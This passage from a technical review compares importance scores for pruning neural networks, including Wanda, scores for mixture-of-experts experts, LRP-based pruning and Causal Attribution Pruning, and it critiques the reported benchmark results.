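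$$\sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{tj})^2} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2 .$$

Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative effects don't cancel. It also gives large effects extra weight, so a rare but large effect counts for more than it would in a mean absolute value. For the ten inputs above, the same rule, with its result divided by $\sqrt{10}$, gives 0.10 for A, 0.28 for B and 1 for C. It keeps B and, unlike the maximum, doesn't rely on a single input.

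Sun and colleagues compared the $\ell_2$ norm with the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of absolute values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute value. The $\ell_1$ norm gives the same ranking as the mean absolute value. They report that $\ell_2$ tended to work better than either, possibly because it is smoother. Their comparison is one of the few direct tests of combining rules on otherwise identical scores.

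Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of weights from each output. In language models this worked consistently better than comparing all the weights in a layer, but the advantage didn't appear in image classifiers. Removing half the weights from LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model, lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, and to 46.9% when the smallest weights were removed instead. Wanda's calibration set was 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text.

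Wanda measures the change in a single neuron's output. Sun and colleagues compare this to applying *Optimal Brain Damage* to each neuron separately, with that neuron's output in place of the training loss. A weight that causes a large change in a neuron's output will therefore score high even if no later component depends on that output.

Wanda scores all the weights in a layer on the same calibration tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change their ranking. But experts process different numbers of tokens, so dividing each expert's score by its token count can reverse their ranking.

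### The damage from removing an expert

A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory, even those a given token doesn't use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* that removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts reduces the memory needed to load it from 56.9 to 29.9 gigabytes.

For each token $t$ the router selects a set of experts $\mathcal{E}_t$ and gives each a gate weight $g_{i,t}$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $f_{i,t}$ is the output vector of expert $i$, the layer's output is

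$$y_t = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}_t} g_{i,t}\,f_{i,t}.$$

Removing expert $j$ changes nothing on tokens that the router sent elsewhere. On a token that used $j$, three things happen: the term $g_{j,t}f_{j,t}$ disappears, the router brings in the next expert on its list, and the gate weights of the other experts shift so that they still add up to 1. Liu and colleagues write the total change as

$$\Delta_{j,t} = g_{j,t}\,f_{j,t} + \rho_{j,t},$$

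where $\rho_{j,t}$ contains both rerouting effects. They define the exact damage as the length of $\Delta_{j,t}$ added up over all tokens that used the expert. Computing it means redoing the routing once for every candidate expert. Leaving out $\rho_{j,t}$ gives a proxy that a single ordinary pass over the calibration set can supply:

$$\hat D_j = \sum_{t:\, j\in\mathcal{E}_t} g_{j,t}\,\lVert f_{j,t}\rVert_2 .$$

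In practice the two measures chose nearly the same experts, although the proxy could be badly wrong because the replacement expert's output might be similar to the deleted one's or quite different. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models by both measures on about half a million tokens of C4, then compared which experts each measure placed in the lowest 25% and the lowest 50%. The overlap was mostly close to or above 0.95, and the lowest was around 0.85, for Qwen3 at 25%.

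That agreement concerns the output of one layer when one expert is missing. "Exact" damage in this sense does not measure how much the change in that layer affects the model's final answer, or what happens when a quarter of the experts are removed together.

### A family of expert scores

The proxy contains three kinds of information: how often the router uses the expert, how much gate weight it gives the expert, and how large the expert's output is. Liu and colleagues turn each into an adjustable setting. With $N_j$ for the number of tokens routed to expert $j$, their family of scores is

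$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}}\sum_{t:\, j\in\mathcal{E}_t} g_{j,t}^{\,\alpha}\;\lVert f_{j,t}\rVert_2^{\,\beta}.$$

If $b = 0$, the score is a sum, so experts that receive more tokens score higher. If $b = 1$, dividing by $N_j$ turns the sum into an average per routed token. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each be 0, 1 or 2, and an exponent of 0 removes its factor from the score.

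Four earlier scores are special cases. With all three parameters set to 0, each routed token adds 1, so the score is Frequency, the count that Muzio and colleagues used. With only $\alpha$ set to 1, the score is the sum of the gate weights, which is SEER, their softer version of Frequency. With only $\beta$ set to 1, it is the sum of the output norms, which is EAN (expert activation norm), from *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With all three set to 1, it is the average of gate weight times output norm over the routed tokens. This is REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) proposed in *REAP the Experts*.

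| Score | $(b,\alpha,\beta)$ | What each routed token adds | Averaged per routed token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | no |
| SEER | (0, 1, 0) | gate weight | no |
| EAN | (0, 0, 1) | output norm | no |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | gate weight × norm | yes |
| MAN | (1, 0, 1) | output norm | yes |
| MSAN | (1, 0, 2) | squared norm | yes |
| RCN | (0, 1, 1) | gate weight × norm | no |
| RCE | (0, 2, 2) | squared gate weight × squared norm | no |

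The last four names stand for mean activation norm, mean squared activation norm, routed contribution norm (RCN) and routed contribution energy. Liu and colleagues derived all four from the family. RCN is the damage proxy itself.

Suppose the router sends 1,000 calibration tokens to a frequently used expert whose output always has norm 1, and ten tokens to a rarely used expert whose output always has norm 20. Ignoring gate weights, EAN is 1,000 for the frequently used expert and 200 for the rarely used one, so pruning by EAN removes the rarely used expert. MAN is 1 and 20 respectively, so pruning by MAN removes the frequently used expert.

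Small differences in a formula can have the same effect. Unlike the version of EAN above, the one printed by Jaiswal and colleagues appears to take the $\ell_2$ norm over all tokens separately for each output dimension, then add up the dimensions. If the outputs are spread over the dimensions in a similar way, this score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The busy expert would get a score proportional to $\sqrt{1000}\times 1 \approx 32$ and the rare expert one proportional to $\sqrt{10}\times 20 \approx 63$, so the rare expert would stay. SEER also exists in two versions. Muzio and colleagues added up the router's probability for an expert over all tokens, including those the expert never processed, whereas the family counts only tokens routed to that expert. Anyone comparing published results for "EAN" or "SEER" should check which calculation the code performs.

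Which of the two experts should stay depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. The sum estimates the total damage over the calibration set, so it gives the right answer if users will send the same mixture of inputs. But if the calibration set consists of web pages and users mostly write code, an expert for code may be selected rarely during calibration but often in use. Lasby and colleagues make this argument for REAP, warning that an average over all tokens may mostly reflect usage and so lead to pruning specialist experts that contribute a lot whenever the router selects them. REAP instead averages only over the tokens routed to each expert. However, an average over ten tokens is much less reliable than one over 1,000, and it is undefined for an expert that received no calibration tokens.

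How scores are combined also affects which experts rank highest. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) picked eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the starting point for a smaller model without a router. Three scores that increase with how often an expert is used produced nearly identical sets. Averaging the router's probability over only the tokens routed to the expert produced a very different set. This average and a variant that also includes output size were the best of the simple scores after the smaller model was retrained to imitate the original.

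### Do different calibration sets condemn the same experts?

Liu and colleagues tested Lasby's concern by scoring the experts of the same four models on three calibration sets: C4 for general text, a collection of programming exercises, and a collection of mathematics problems. For each model, they measured how much the three lists of discarded experts overlapped at 25% and 50% removal.

Dividing by the number of routed tokens, which changes $b$ from 0 to 1, had the largest effect and raised the overlap substantially at both levels. Dropping the gate weights raised it further, and scores that included the size of the output overlapped more than scores based only on routing. Squaring the output norm made little difference. MAN and MSAN had the highest overlap.

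Jaiswal and colleagues had reported the opposite, that expert usage did not depend strongly on the choice of calibration set. The difference in models may explain part of the disagreement. They used Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, while the models in the newer study have 64 or 128, so an expert can more easily be used heavily for code and hardly at all for ordinary prose.

A score could have high overlap and still be consistently wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested the norm of an expert's weights, which uses no data and so would give perfect overlap across any calibration sets. MAN and MSAN therefore have to be judged by how the pruned models perform.

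### General pruning: MAN and MSAN on four models

For general pruning, where the model's future tasks are unknown, Liu and colleagues computed all scores on C4 and removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the experts in each layer, without retraining. They tested the pruned models on 16 benchmarks in coding, creative writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The scores they compared included Frequency, SEER, EAN, REAP and MoNE. MoNE is outside the family and uses how much an expert's output varies. The table gives average performance in percent.

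| Model | Unpruned | Best earlier score | Better of MAN and MSAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (7B) | 39.6 | 17.3 (REAP) | 18.6 (MAN) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 44.3 | 20.9 (EAN) | 23.7 (MSAN) |
| ERNIE-4.5 (21B) | 65.4 | 45.6 (REAP) | 48.5 (MAN) |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 72.4 | 61.9 (REAP) | 70.7 (MAN) |

The gain over the best earlier score averages 4.0 percentage points, but more than half of the total comes from Qwen3. OLMoE and DeepSeek lost between 47% and 70% of their average performance, depending on the score, and nearly all of their coding ability under every score. Those two rows therefore compare badly damaged models. Removing only an eighth of the experts gives a fairer test. With the better of the two new scores, OLMoE then reached 31.7%, compared with 29.3% with REAP, and DeepSeek reached 33.9%, compared with 27.1% with MoNE.

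The averages also depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Liu and colleagues averaged six columns, of which one combines all eight multiple-choice tests and two cover coding. Coding accounts for most of MAN's advantage on Qwen3. On EvalPlus, a set of programming tests, the unpruned model scored 87.1%, the model pruned with MAN scored 86.8%, and the one pruned with REAP scored 59.9%. Models pruned with the other four importance scores got almost zero. In creative writing, Frequency did better than MAN, with 63.2% against 57.0%, and the unpruned model scored 64.4%.

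Removing half of Qwen3's experts made this tradeoff much larger. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, MAN scored 79.2% and EAN scored 3.6%. In creative writing, MAN scored 28.1% and EAN scored 53.0%. "Better for general use" therefore means better on this particular mixture of tasks, and EAN would have been the better choice for someone who wanted a model for writing stories.

Liu and colleagues also computed the scores on programming exercises and reran all 16 benchmarks. MAN or MSAN had the highest overall average in every setting, and between them they beat REAP in nine of ten direct comparisons, so the results don't depend only on C4.

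The general comparison leaves out RCN, the score closest to exact damage. The overlap results suggest that RCN might do worse than MAN in that comparison. If it did, a score that measures damage on the calibration set more accurately would be a worse guide to damage elsewhere.

### Task-specific pruning

For a model with one known job, the advice is instead to compute the scores on data from that job and to keep the information about routing frequency and gate weights. This is sensible because, if the calibration set resembles the inputs the model will receive, how often the router uses an expert on that set indicates how often it will use that expert later.

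The experiments support this less firmly than they support the general advice. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and pruning level, scoring experts on programming exercises for coding tests and on mathematics problems for mathematics tests. RCN or RCE had the best average rank in three of the six. REAP, EAN and MAN were best in the others. MAN, the score designed for general use, was best on ERNIE at 50% removal.

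RCN and REAP use the same gate weights and output norms, so comparing them isolates the effect of including frequency in the score. Each ranked higher in three of the six combinations. Comparing RCN with EAN isolates the effect of gate weights, and RCN, which includes them, ranked higher in four of the six. On this evidence, gate weights probably help a little when the data match the task, and whether frequency helps depends on the model.

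Frequency alone can choose badly even with suitable data. Lasby and colleagues pruned much larger models after calibrating on data that included code. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3-Coder-480B averaged 1.0% on two coding benchmarks under Frequency, 58.0% under EAN and 61.9% under REAP, compared with 63.6% for the unpruned model. The same test on Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, gave 5.6%, 48.7% and 62.4%, compared with 63.1% unpruned. The choice of score matters most when the cuts are deep enough to remove experts that the model needs. At 25% removal on the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, results under the three scores were within half a point of each other.

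Matching the calibration data to the task often made a larger difference than the choice of scoring formula. Qwen3 with a quarter of its experts removed by Frequency scored zero on EvalPlus when the calibration data was C4 and 86.2% when it was code. With code, all nine importance scores compared gave EvalPlus results between 85.1% and 87.1%.

But narrower data are not always better. Muzio and colleagues tried separate counts for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, so each subject had its own set of surviving experts. This lowered the score by 7.90 points, about twice the drop from using one shared set based on all subjects. A plausible reason is that each subject had too few questions for reliable counts.

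A newer experiment shows a milder trade-off. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by choosing, in each layer, a set of experts that kept the layer's output close to the original. Calibrating on mathematics gave 40.8% on a mathematics benchmark and 58.5% on MMLU, while calibrating on C4 gave 38.9% and 61.7%. Each calibration set gave the better score on the test it resembled. But both pruned versions beat the unpruned model, which scored 36.5% on the mathematics benchmark and 56.3% on MMLU, so gaps of two or three points between them are weak evidence about which experts the model needed.

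## How well do low scores pick out components that can be removed?

To prune a network using a ranking of its components, researchers must also decide which components to compare with each other, how many to remove at a time, and whether to rescore the components or retrain the network between removals. These decisions can affect the result as much as the choice of score, so a comparison of two scores is fair only if the rest of the procedure is the same.

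### The pruning procedure

Yeom and colleagues describe pruning as a loop:

1. Score every component on the calibration set.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring group, along with any connections that no longer lead anywhere.
3. If there is enough data and computing time, retrain what remains.
4. Stop if the network is small enough or has become too inaccurate. Otherwise return to step 1.

One-shot pruning stops after step 2.

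What pruning saves depends on the size of the components removed. Removing single weights (unstructured pruning) usually does the least damage at a given sparsity, but it leaves zeros scattered through matrices of the original size, and current hardware gains little speed from them. Removing whole heads, neurons or filters makes the matrices smaller. After Michel and colleagues removed half the attention heads of BERT, an early Google language model, the model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9% more with one example at a time.

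Pruning also requires choosing which components to rank against each other. As with experts, one can rank them within each layer or across the whole network. Ranking across the whole network can remove every component in a layer whose scores are low only because of their scale. In some of Yeom and colleagues' runs, pruning removed so many filters from one place that no path remained from the image to the output. Wanda ranks weights within smaller groups, each consisting of one row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that feed one output neuron.

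The best way to rank components depends on the score. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues pruned OPT-125M, a small Meta language model, Wanda worked best with ranking within rows, while LRP and gradient scores worked best with a single list. This is probably because LRP scores are shares of the same output in every layer, while the changes that Wanda measures differ in typical size between neurons and layers.

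Rescoring requires another pass over the calibration set in every round. Retraining takes far more computation, but it lets the remaining weights adapt, which also makes differences between the scores harder to see. When Yeom and colleagues removed 30% of the filters in VGG-16 and retrained it on CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 93.0% and 93.5% for all four criteria they compared, including weight magnitude. Skipping retraining leaves the original weights unchanged, so Yang and colleagues could keep one copy of T5 and derive a differently pruned version for each task on demand.

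### Attention heads in translation models and BERT

Michel and colleagues tested a translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer and a version of BERT with 144 heads in total. Ablating one head at a time suggested that almost all of them were dispensable. They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, this made no statistically significant difference in any layer. In the translation model, it usually mattered little. The exception was the last layer in which the decoder (the half that writes the translation) reads from the encoder (the half that processes the source sentence). Keeping only one head there lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

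Michel and colleagues could remove far fewer heads from across the whole network than one would expect from the single-head ablations alone. They ranked all heads by their layer-normalised gradient score and removed the lowest-scoring ones first, in steps of 10%, without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and about 40% from BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply.

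The number of heads that could be removed also depended on their position. Removing more than 60% of the heads that connect decoder to encoder ruined the translations, but BLEU stayed around 30 with only a fifth of the heads left within either the encoder or the decoder. In a smaller translation model, the surplus of heads developed during training. After one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the scores identified no heads that could be removed without hurting performance. From the tenth pass on, up to 40% of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score.

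In a better-known and seemingly much stronger result from the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are easier, they kept four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the input, and continued training the encoder with an added penalty for every gate that was likely to stay open. The gates settled almost completely at 0 or 1, and a larger penalty closed more of them. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the lost heads. Because this method does not prune by a ranking of scores, the result does not show that importance scores can find large numbers of useless heads, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of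 that.

This procedure has two advantages over a ranking: training closes the gates jointly, so it can take account of which heads remain, and the weights of those heads adapt as the others are removed. It also pruned only heads within the encoder, which Michel and colleagues found relatively dispensable. The gap between 79% and 20% therefore does not measure how good any score is.

Voita and colleagues used LRP separately, to find the heads that contributed most to the model's top prediction. Many of these heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, and heads with such functions were also the last to be pruned by the gates. LRP and the gates therefore identified broadly the same heads as most important. But pruning depends on identifying the least important heads, so a match on those would be stronger evidence for pruning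 by LRP score.

Learned gates are still used to find circuits, the small subnetworks that perform a single task. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks for everything from whole blocks down to neurons in a single training run, with a separate penalty for each size of component. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combine attribution scores with learned gates in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first use attribution patching to discard the lowest-scoring connections, then learn which of the rest to keep. They report that this took 46% less time than the baseline algorithms and was just as faithful to the full model. At high sparsity, attribution patching alone removed some heads that the model needs for the task with two names. These heads affect the answer indirectly, by steering later heads away from the repeated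 name.

### What LRP adds in image classifiers

The case for using attribution to decide what to prune is strongest in image classifiers. Yeom and colleagues compared LRP with weight size, the gradient alone, and the first-order score. They removed 55% of a ResNet-50's filters and retrained the rest to recognise 15 kinds of scene. Accuracy was 85.4% with LRP, 80.3% with the first-order score and 80.2% with weight size, compared with 88.3% for the unpruned network.

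Those networks lost the same number of filters, but their computational savings can differ because a filter in one layer can require far more arithmetic than a filter in another. On the same scenes, a VGG-16 pruned with LRP reached 84.0% and needed 6.94 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, while one pruned with the first-order score reached 83.0% and needed 4.66 billion. The first-order score may have been the better choice here for someone who wants a faster network.

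In a further experiment, Yeom and colleagues trained networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on simple two-dimensional patterns and removed 1,000 neurons without retraining. The classifications stayed largely intact whether they chose the neurons by LRP or by weight size. But the 250 neurons that LRP ranked lowest and the 250 that weight size ranked lowest overlapped by only 0.2% to 9.8%, depending on the pattern, when chance alone would give about 8%. An oversized network can have many different sets of components that are safe to remove, so a successful deletion doesn't prove that the score has identified *the* unimportant components.

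### Why scores go stale

A score measures a component's importance in a particular network, so it can become inaccurate once other components are removed. If two filters detect the same edge, each may score low because the other is there, and once one is removed, the other's old score is too low. Rescoring after every small removal seems the obvious remedy, and Yeom and colleagues rescored after removing each 5% of filters.

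But Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, argue that rescoring can make pruning worse. Suppose a network has to distinguish cats from dogs, and one round of pruning removes filters it needed for cats. This weakens the "cat" output. LRP works backwards from that output, so the remaining cat filters receive less relevance and move down the ranking, and the next round removes them too. The new scores are accurate for the pruned network but misleading about which filters the original network needed. Starting every image with the same relevance, as Yeom and colleagues did, should weaken this effect, because the total relevance then doesn't depend on the strength of the output.

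Yasui and colleagues tested their argument on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Each classifier had to stay accurate on only two randomly chosen categories. They scored the filters using 30 images per category, removed up to 95% of them without retraining, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy averaged over all pruning levels.

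| Network | Weight size | LRP, scored once | LRP, rescored every 5% | LRP, rescored with accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 with normalisation | 0.394 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

Rescoring alone helped both versions of VGG-16 and slightly hurt both ResNets. The accuracies for individual categories fit the proposed spiral. Once accuracy on one category began to fall under either of the ordinary LRP methods, it quickly collapsed, and the network eventually gave the same answer for every image.

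The method in the last column also checks accuracy after each removal. It computes the harmonic mean of the categories' accuracies (the number of categories divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their accuracies), which falls heavily when any one category does badly. With two categories, accuracies of 90% and 90% give 0.90, 100% and 80% give 0.89, and the method counts the mean as zero if either accuracy is zero. When the mean drops, the method undoes the removal and tries removing half as many filters. If removing even the single lowest-scoring filter does harm, it tries up to ten low-scoring filters one at a time and deletes the one that does the least damage.

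Adding the same checks to pruning by weight size, a criterion that ignores the data, raised its average on VGG-16 from 0.429 to 0.812. That was higher than LRP's average without the checks, though LRP with the checks reached 0.864. A better importance score therefore helped, but measuring the actual damage and undoing bad deletions helped more. The checks add computing time, which grows with the number of images because a larger set reveals more small losses of accuracy and so triggers more retries. Yasui and colleagues consider this acceptable for a network that is compressed once and then used for a long time.

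### LRP against Wanda in language models

One-shot pruning is common in large language models because retraining takes a lot of compute and even rescoring is slow. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights from three Llama-family models, choosing which to remove by LRP, Wanda or weight size. They scored the weights on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, ranked the weights within each row, and repeated the procedure with three sets of passages. Each cell below gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, followed by average accuracy in percent on seven tasks.

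| Model | Unpruned | Weight size | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 / 48.7 | 24.42 / 41.4 | 11.52 / 45.5 | 11.85 / 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 / 59.7 | 16.13 / 51.3 | 6.94 / 55.9 | 7.14 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 / 63.9 | 206.82 / 38.8 | 9.86 / 57.1 | 9.82 / 55.2 |

Both methods work far better than pruning by weight size, which leaves Llama-3-8B practically unusable. Wanda is slightly better of the two, with higher accuracy in all three models, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, and lower perplexity in two. The perplexities for Llama-3-8B are too close to separate, given the variation between calibration sets.

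This result is disappointing for attribution because Wanda ignores everything that happens later in the network. The choice of ranking may explain it. The experiment used the row-by-row ranking that Sun and colleagues had found best for Wanda, but LRP did better with a single list on OPT-125M. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that ranking within rows may not be the best strategy.

The size of the calibration set also matters. Wanda's scores barely changed when they were computed from a single passage, while LRP's varied much more, so averaging over more passages should help LRP more. With 8,192 passages, LRP brought TinyLlama's perplexity down to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. But LRP takes about five seconds per passage on this model and Wanda about one, so the LRP run takes over eleven hours and the Wanda run about two minutes. LRP also needs roughly 60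 gigabytes of memory to process one passage, compared with 5 for Wanda. Wanda's existing code ran out of memory beyond 1,024 passages, so it is unclear whether more data would have improved Wanda's results too.

Neither method made deeper cuts safe. Removing 60% of the weights typically degraded the models badly.

### Extracting the part that does one task

LRP did better when Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues pruned a model to keep a single ability. They scored the components of OPT-125M on six sets of 128 sentences for the task with two names, then removed the lowest-scoring components first and tracked whether the model still picked the right name. A method that can remove more components before accuracy drops has found a smaller circuit.

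For single weights in the MLPs, LRP and Wanda both found much smaller circuits than gradients or activation size did. LRP's circuit was the smallest when each method used its preferred ranking. This result differs from the one for general compression, plausibly because LRP starts from the answer to the task, while Wanda also favours weights that handle grammar or punctuation. In TinyLlama, LRP also gave high scores to fewer weights than Wanda did, which is consistent with this explanation.

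LRP was also the best method for removing whole MLP neurons, although the resulting circuits were larger than when single weights were removed. Every method that could score attention heads did badly at choosing which ones to remove. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues conclude that all the heads in this model contribute jointly to the task. Wanda could not be included in the attention-head comparison because it scores only single weights.

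### Removing unwanted behaviour

The same scores can help to remove an ability. Let $\bar R_c^{\text{general}}$ be a component's average LRP score on ordinary text and $\bar R_c^{\text{toxic}}$ its average on prompts that elicit toxic replies. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues rank the components by the difference

$$\bar R_c^{\text{diff}} = \bar R_c^{\text{general}} - \bar R_c^{\text{toxic}}$$

and remove those with the lowest values. A neuron that scores 0.2 on ordinary text and 0.9 on toxic prompts has a difference of −0.7, so it goes before a neuron that scores 0.9 on both, whose difference is 0. The second neuron contributes just as much to the toxic replies, but the model also needs it for everything else.

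The toxic set was 93 prompts to which OPT-125M gave replies that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity on Perspective, Google's automatic rater. The general set was 128 prompts from C4. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layers of the MLPs, clearly lowered average toxicity without worsening perplexity on Wikipedia text, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Pruning with LRP scores reduced toxicity more than pruning with Wanda or gradients.

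But the reported changes for individual prompts are for the same 93 prompts used to compute the scores, and the paper describes no separate set of toxic prompts for testing. The neurons could therefore be specific to these prompts. The prompts were also chosen because the intact model's replies to them were extremely toxic, so almost any change to its replies is likely to lower the average toxicity. The comparison with Wanda and gradients partly addresses this concern, because removals based on those methods also changed the model but helped less. Removing 100 random neurons, and then trying new prompts, would show how much of the improvement is specific to toxicity.

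In a second experiment, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues collected 53 prompts to which the model gave repetitive replies, in which at most half of the tokens were distinct. Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, made the replies less repetitive without raising perplexity. This experiment has the same weakness as the first, because they measured the change on the prompts used for scoring. Some of those prompts explicitly ask for repetition, including "Repeat this forever:" and "Copy this:", so a model that stops repeating itself there has arguably become worse at following instructions.

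These experiments show that subtracting scores can find a few neurons with a large effect on chosen examples but little effect on perplexity. They don't yet show that the model has lost a general tendency to be toxic.

### Causal Attribution Pruning

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), meant to preserve a model's ability to solve problems step by step. CAP scores each attention head by ablating it, rather than by using a backward pass as LRP does, on a few hundred problems in mathematics, science and common sense. It measures each head's effect on three to five separate subsets and takes the median, because some ablations cause a huge rise on a few examples.

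CAP uses the head scores to choose individual weights to remove, rather than removing whole low-scoring heads. It rescales the scores to run from 1 to 10, multiplies the size of each weight by its head's rescaled score, ranks the products in a single list, and removes the weights with the lowest ones. A weight in the most important head is therefore removed only if it is less than a tenth the size of the weights removed from the least important head. Sheth and colleagues also tried removing whole heads, but a few wrong choices sharply reduced both accuracy and the quality of ordinary text.

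CAP gives every MLP weight the average factor of the attention heads in its layer, assuming that an MLP matters where those heads matter. It doesn't directly measure the importance of the MLPs, which hold most of the weights.

The table gives accuracy in percent with Wanda, then with CAP, on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that need several steps (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). Both models are versions trained to follow instructions.

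| Model and sparsity | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unpruned | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 8.37 / 8.44 |
| 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.70 / 9.57 |
| 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 55.6 / 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B, unpruned | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.20 |
| 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 | 5.83 / 5.85 |
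| 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 | 5.89 / 5.93 |
| 50% | 11.5 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 53.0 | 44.7 / 52.6 | 9.82 / 10.5 |

At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP is more accurate than Wanda in nine of twelve comparisons. On Mistral, none of the six differences exceeds 1.5 points. The argument for CAP therefore depends on the Llama-3 results, especially on the science questions at 20% sparsity, where CAP scores 70.8% and Wanda scores 43.9%. The claimed 61% relative improvement comes from this comparison.

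It is unclear how reliable these results are. Wanda's score on GSM8K rises from 59.5% to 72.1% when it removes twice as many weights. On the science questions, Mistral loses about 20 points at 10% sparsity under both methods, but regains most of them at 50% under CAP. Heavier pruning is unlikely to make a model better at science. Part of the variation may come from formatting, because the graders read only the final line of each reply and give no credit to a model that knows the answer but formats it wrongly. The results have no error bars to show how much of the variation is due to chance.

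Wanda also does surprisingly badly here. At 50% sparsity, Sheth and colleagues report a perplexity of 55.6 for Llama-3-8B pruned with Wanda, while Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report 9.86, even though the unpruned perplexities are nearly identical. One group pruned the instruction-following version of the model and the other the base version, and their calibration data may have differed too. Still, the gap is large enough that CAP may be outperforming a weak version of Wanda, its only competitor.

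At 50% sparsity, CAP raises Llama-3's perplexity to 428.2, and the model can hardly produce ordinary text. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to CAP's crude treatment of the MLPs. The reliance on weight size probably contributes too, because CAP's formula doesn't include the size of a weight's inputs, and pruning by weight size alone raised the base Llama-3-8B's perplexity to 206.8. On Mistral at 50% sparsity, CAP does better than Wanda, with 27.3% against 11.5% in mathematics, but both methods leave the model close to guessing on the yes-or-no questions. Sheth and colleagues recommend CAP for sparsities of 10% to 30%, and report, without giving figures, that it seemed to do worse than Wanda on a mixture-of-experts model.

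### Where attribution beats simpler criteria

Without retraining, attribution works much better than weight size alone, both in image classifiers that have to keep only a few categories and in language models that lose half their weights. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. It scores each weight by its influence on the network's predictions, summed over all of training. In a small image classifier, removing 70% to 99% of the weights by this score, with no retraining, gave about the same accuracy as an older method that removes small weights and retrains after every step. The outputs also stayed closer to those of the original network. Eichin and colleagues present this as a check on their scores and do not claim to have the best pruning method. The score requires saved copies of the network from throughout its training, which users of a published model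 rarely have.

Wanda is a harder baseline to beat than weight size, though it is almost as simple. For making a general-purpose language model smaller, there is no good evidence that tracing each weight's effect to the output is worth the extra computation. LRP performs roughly as well as Wanda but takes much more computation, and CAP's advantage comes mostly from a few uncertain results. This may be because a general-purpose model uses most of its strong signals for something. If so, it may be enough to know that a weight strongly affects its own neuron, and tracing that effect further may add more noise than information unless the calibration set is very large.

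Attribution is more useful when the pruned model needs to do only one task, or to stop doing one. The score must then distinguish strong signals that serve the task from strong signals that don't, which Wanda cannot do. The evidence for this advantage is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from image classifiers and a language model with 125 million parameters. Attribution also depends on choosing the right output to trace, which is difficult for models that reason at length before answering. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing the tokens of the final answer, the natural choice, led to pruning that destroyed reasoning accuracy but hardly changed perplexity.

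## When can a component be replaced instead of removed?

Something cheap can often take the place of a deleted component: a stored constant, a single matrix, an expert that does the work of two, or a smaller module trained to imitate the original. The cost of a replacement is the loss with the substitute in place minus the loss of the original network. For a component $c$ and a substitute $s$,

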